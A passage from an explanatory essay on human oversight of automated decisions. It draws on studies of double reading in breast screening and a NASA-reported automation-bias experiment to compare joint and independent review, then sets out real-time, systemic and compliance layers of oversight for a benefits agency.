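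Seeing a colleague's decision affects a reviewer's own. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed screening of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. Hiding it made no clear difference to the overall number of cancers found, perhaps because the centres sent disagreements to arbitration. The centres chose their own procedures, so other differences between them could explain some of the results.

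Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, simulated ways of pairing radiologists using screening data from Sweden, England and Norway. Pairing readers with opposite rates of detection or false alarms, which might be expected to make their mistakes less alike, did no better than pairing them at random. Pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates reduced false alarms slightly, from 4.74% to 4.50% in Sweden, because two readers with high false-alarm rates often flag the same healthy women.

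This result is evidence against pairing a sceptic with someone who trusts the AI, but it doesn't rule out pairing people with different knowledge. The model assumed that a scan hard for one reader is equally hard for all the others, so it could not represent a pair like C and D.

### Why crews missed as much as people working alone

Two people who work together may add even less than two who work separately. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. They steered a simulated aircraft and responded to events on a map and several gauges. An automated aid announced the events but failed to report six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

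On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither having a partner nor being prompted to verify each instruction made a significant difference to either number. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, against 3.84 after ordinary training) but missed just as many unreported events.

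A second person might have helped a little, since an experiment of this size could reliably detect only differences of about one error in six. But if partners had noticed events independently, the pairs would have missed only about 0.6 unreported events, and the difference from people working alone would have been large enough to detect. A parallel study with professional pilots included only two-person crews, so it couldn't show whether a second pilot helped.

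The experiment tested joint review. Both students watched the same display, but only one could respond, and the other also had multiplication problems to solve. In joint review, each person can assume the other has checked, and psychologists have found that people often make less effort in a group. In independent review, each person examines the case and records a decision before seeing the other's. The AI Act's rule for biometric matches requires this kind of separate confirmation. Even then, both reviewers may see the same persuasive AI output and make the same mistake. An agency could reduce that risk by hiding the output from one of them, though that person would need longer to decide.

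### Different layers of oversight need different people

Some people who are poor at checking individual cases may be good at another part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers: real-time, systemic and compliance. Here is how their scheme could work in Nevada:

| Layer | Task | Abilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct a wrong ruling before it takes effect | Knowledge of benefit law, sustained attention |
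| Systemic | Find patterns across many rulings and have the tool repaired | Statistics, knowledge of how the AI fails |
| Compliance | Check that the agency meets its legal duties | Knowledge of regulation, authority to demand changes |

A test that plants errors in single rulings would measure only the first set of abilities. It could wrongly exclude an analyst who loses concentration after 20 files but quickly notices when one kind of ruling starts to go wrong.

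The systemic layer can also remove errors that referees miss. If 30 of the 100 wrong rulings cite another state's law, referees who catch 60% of them will report 18. An analyst could recognise the fault from those reports, and repairing it would also prevent the 12 they missed. But referees have to record why they rejected each ruling, and someone has to read their reasons.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily improve oversight. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. They found a risk that responsibility would be spread between the two overseers, and called for clearer roles. They also applied the framework to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises helped clarify who was responsible for what, but did not measure whether dividing oversight into layers reduces errors.
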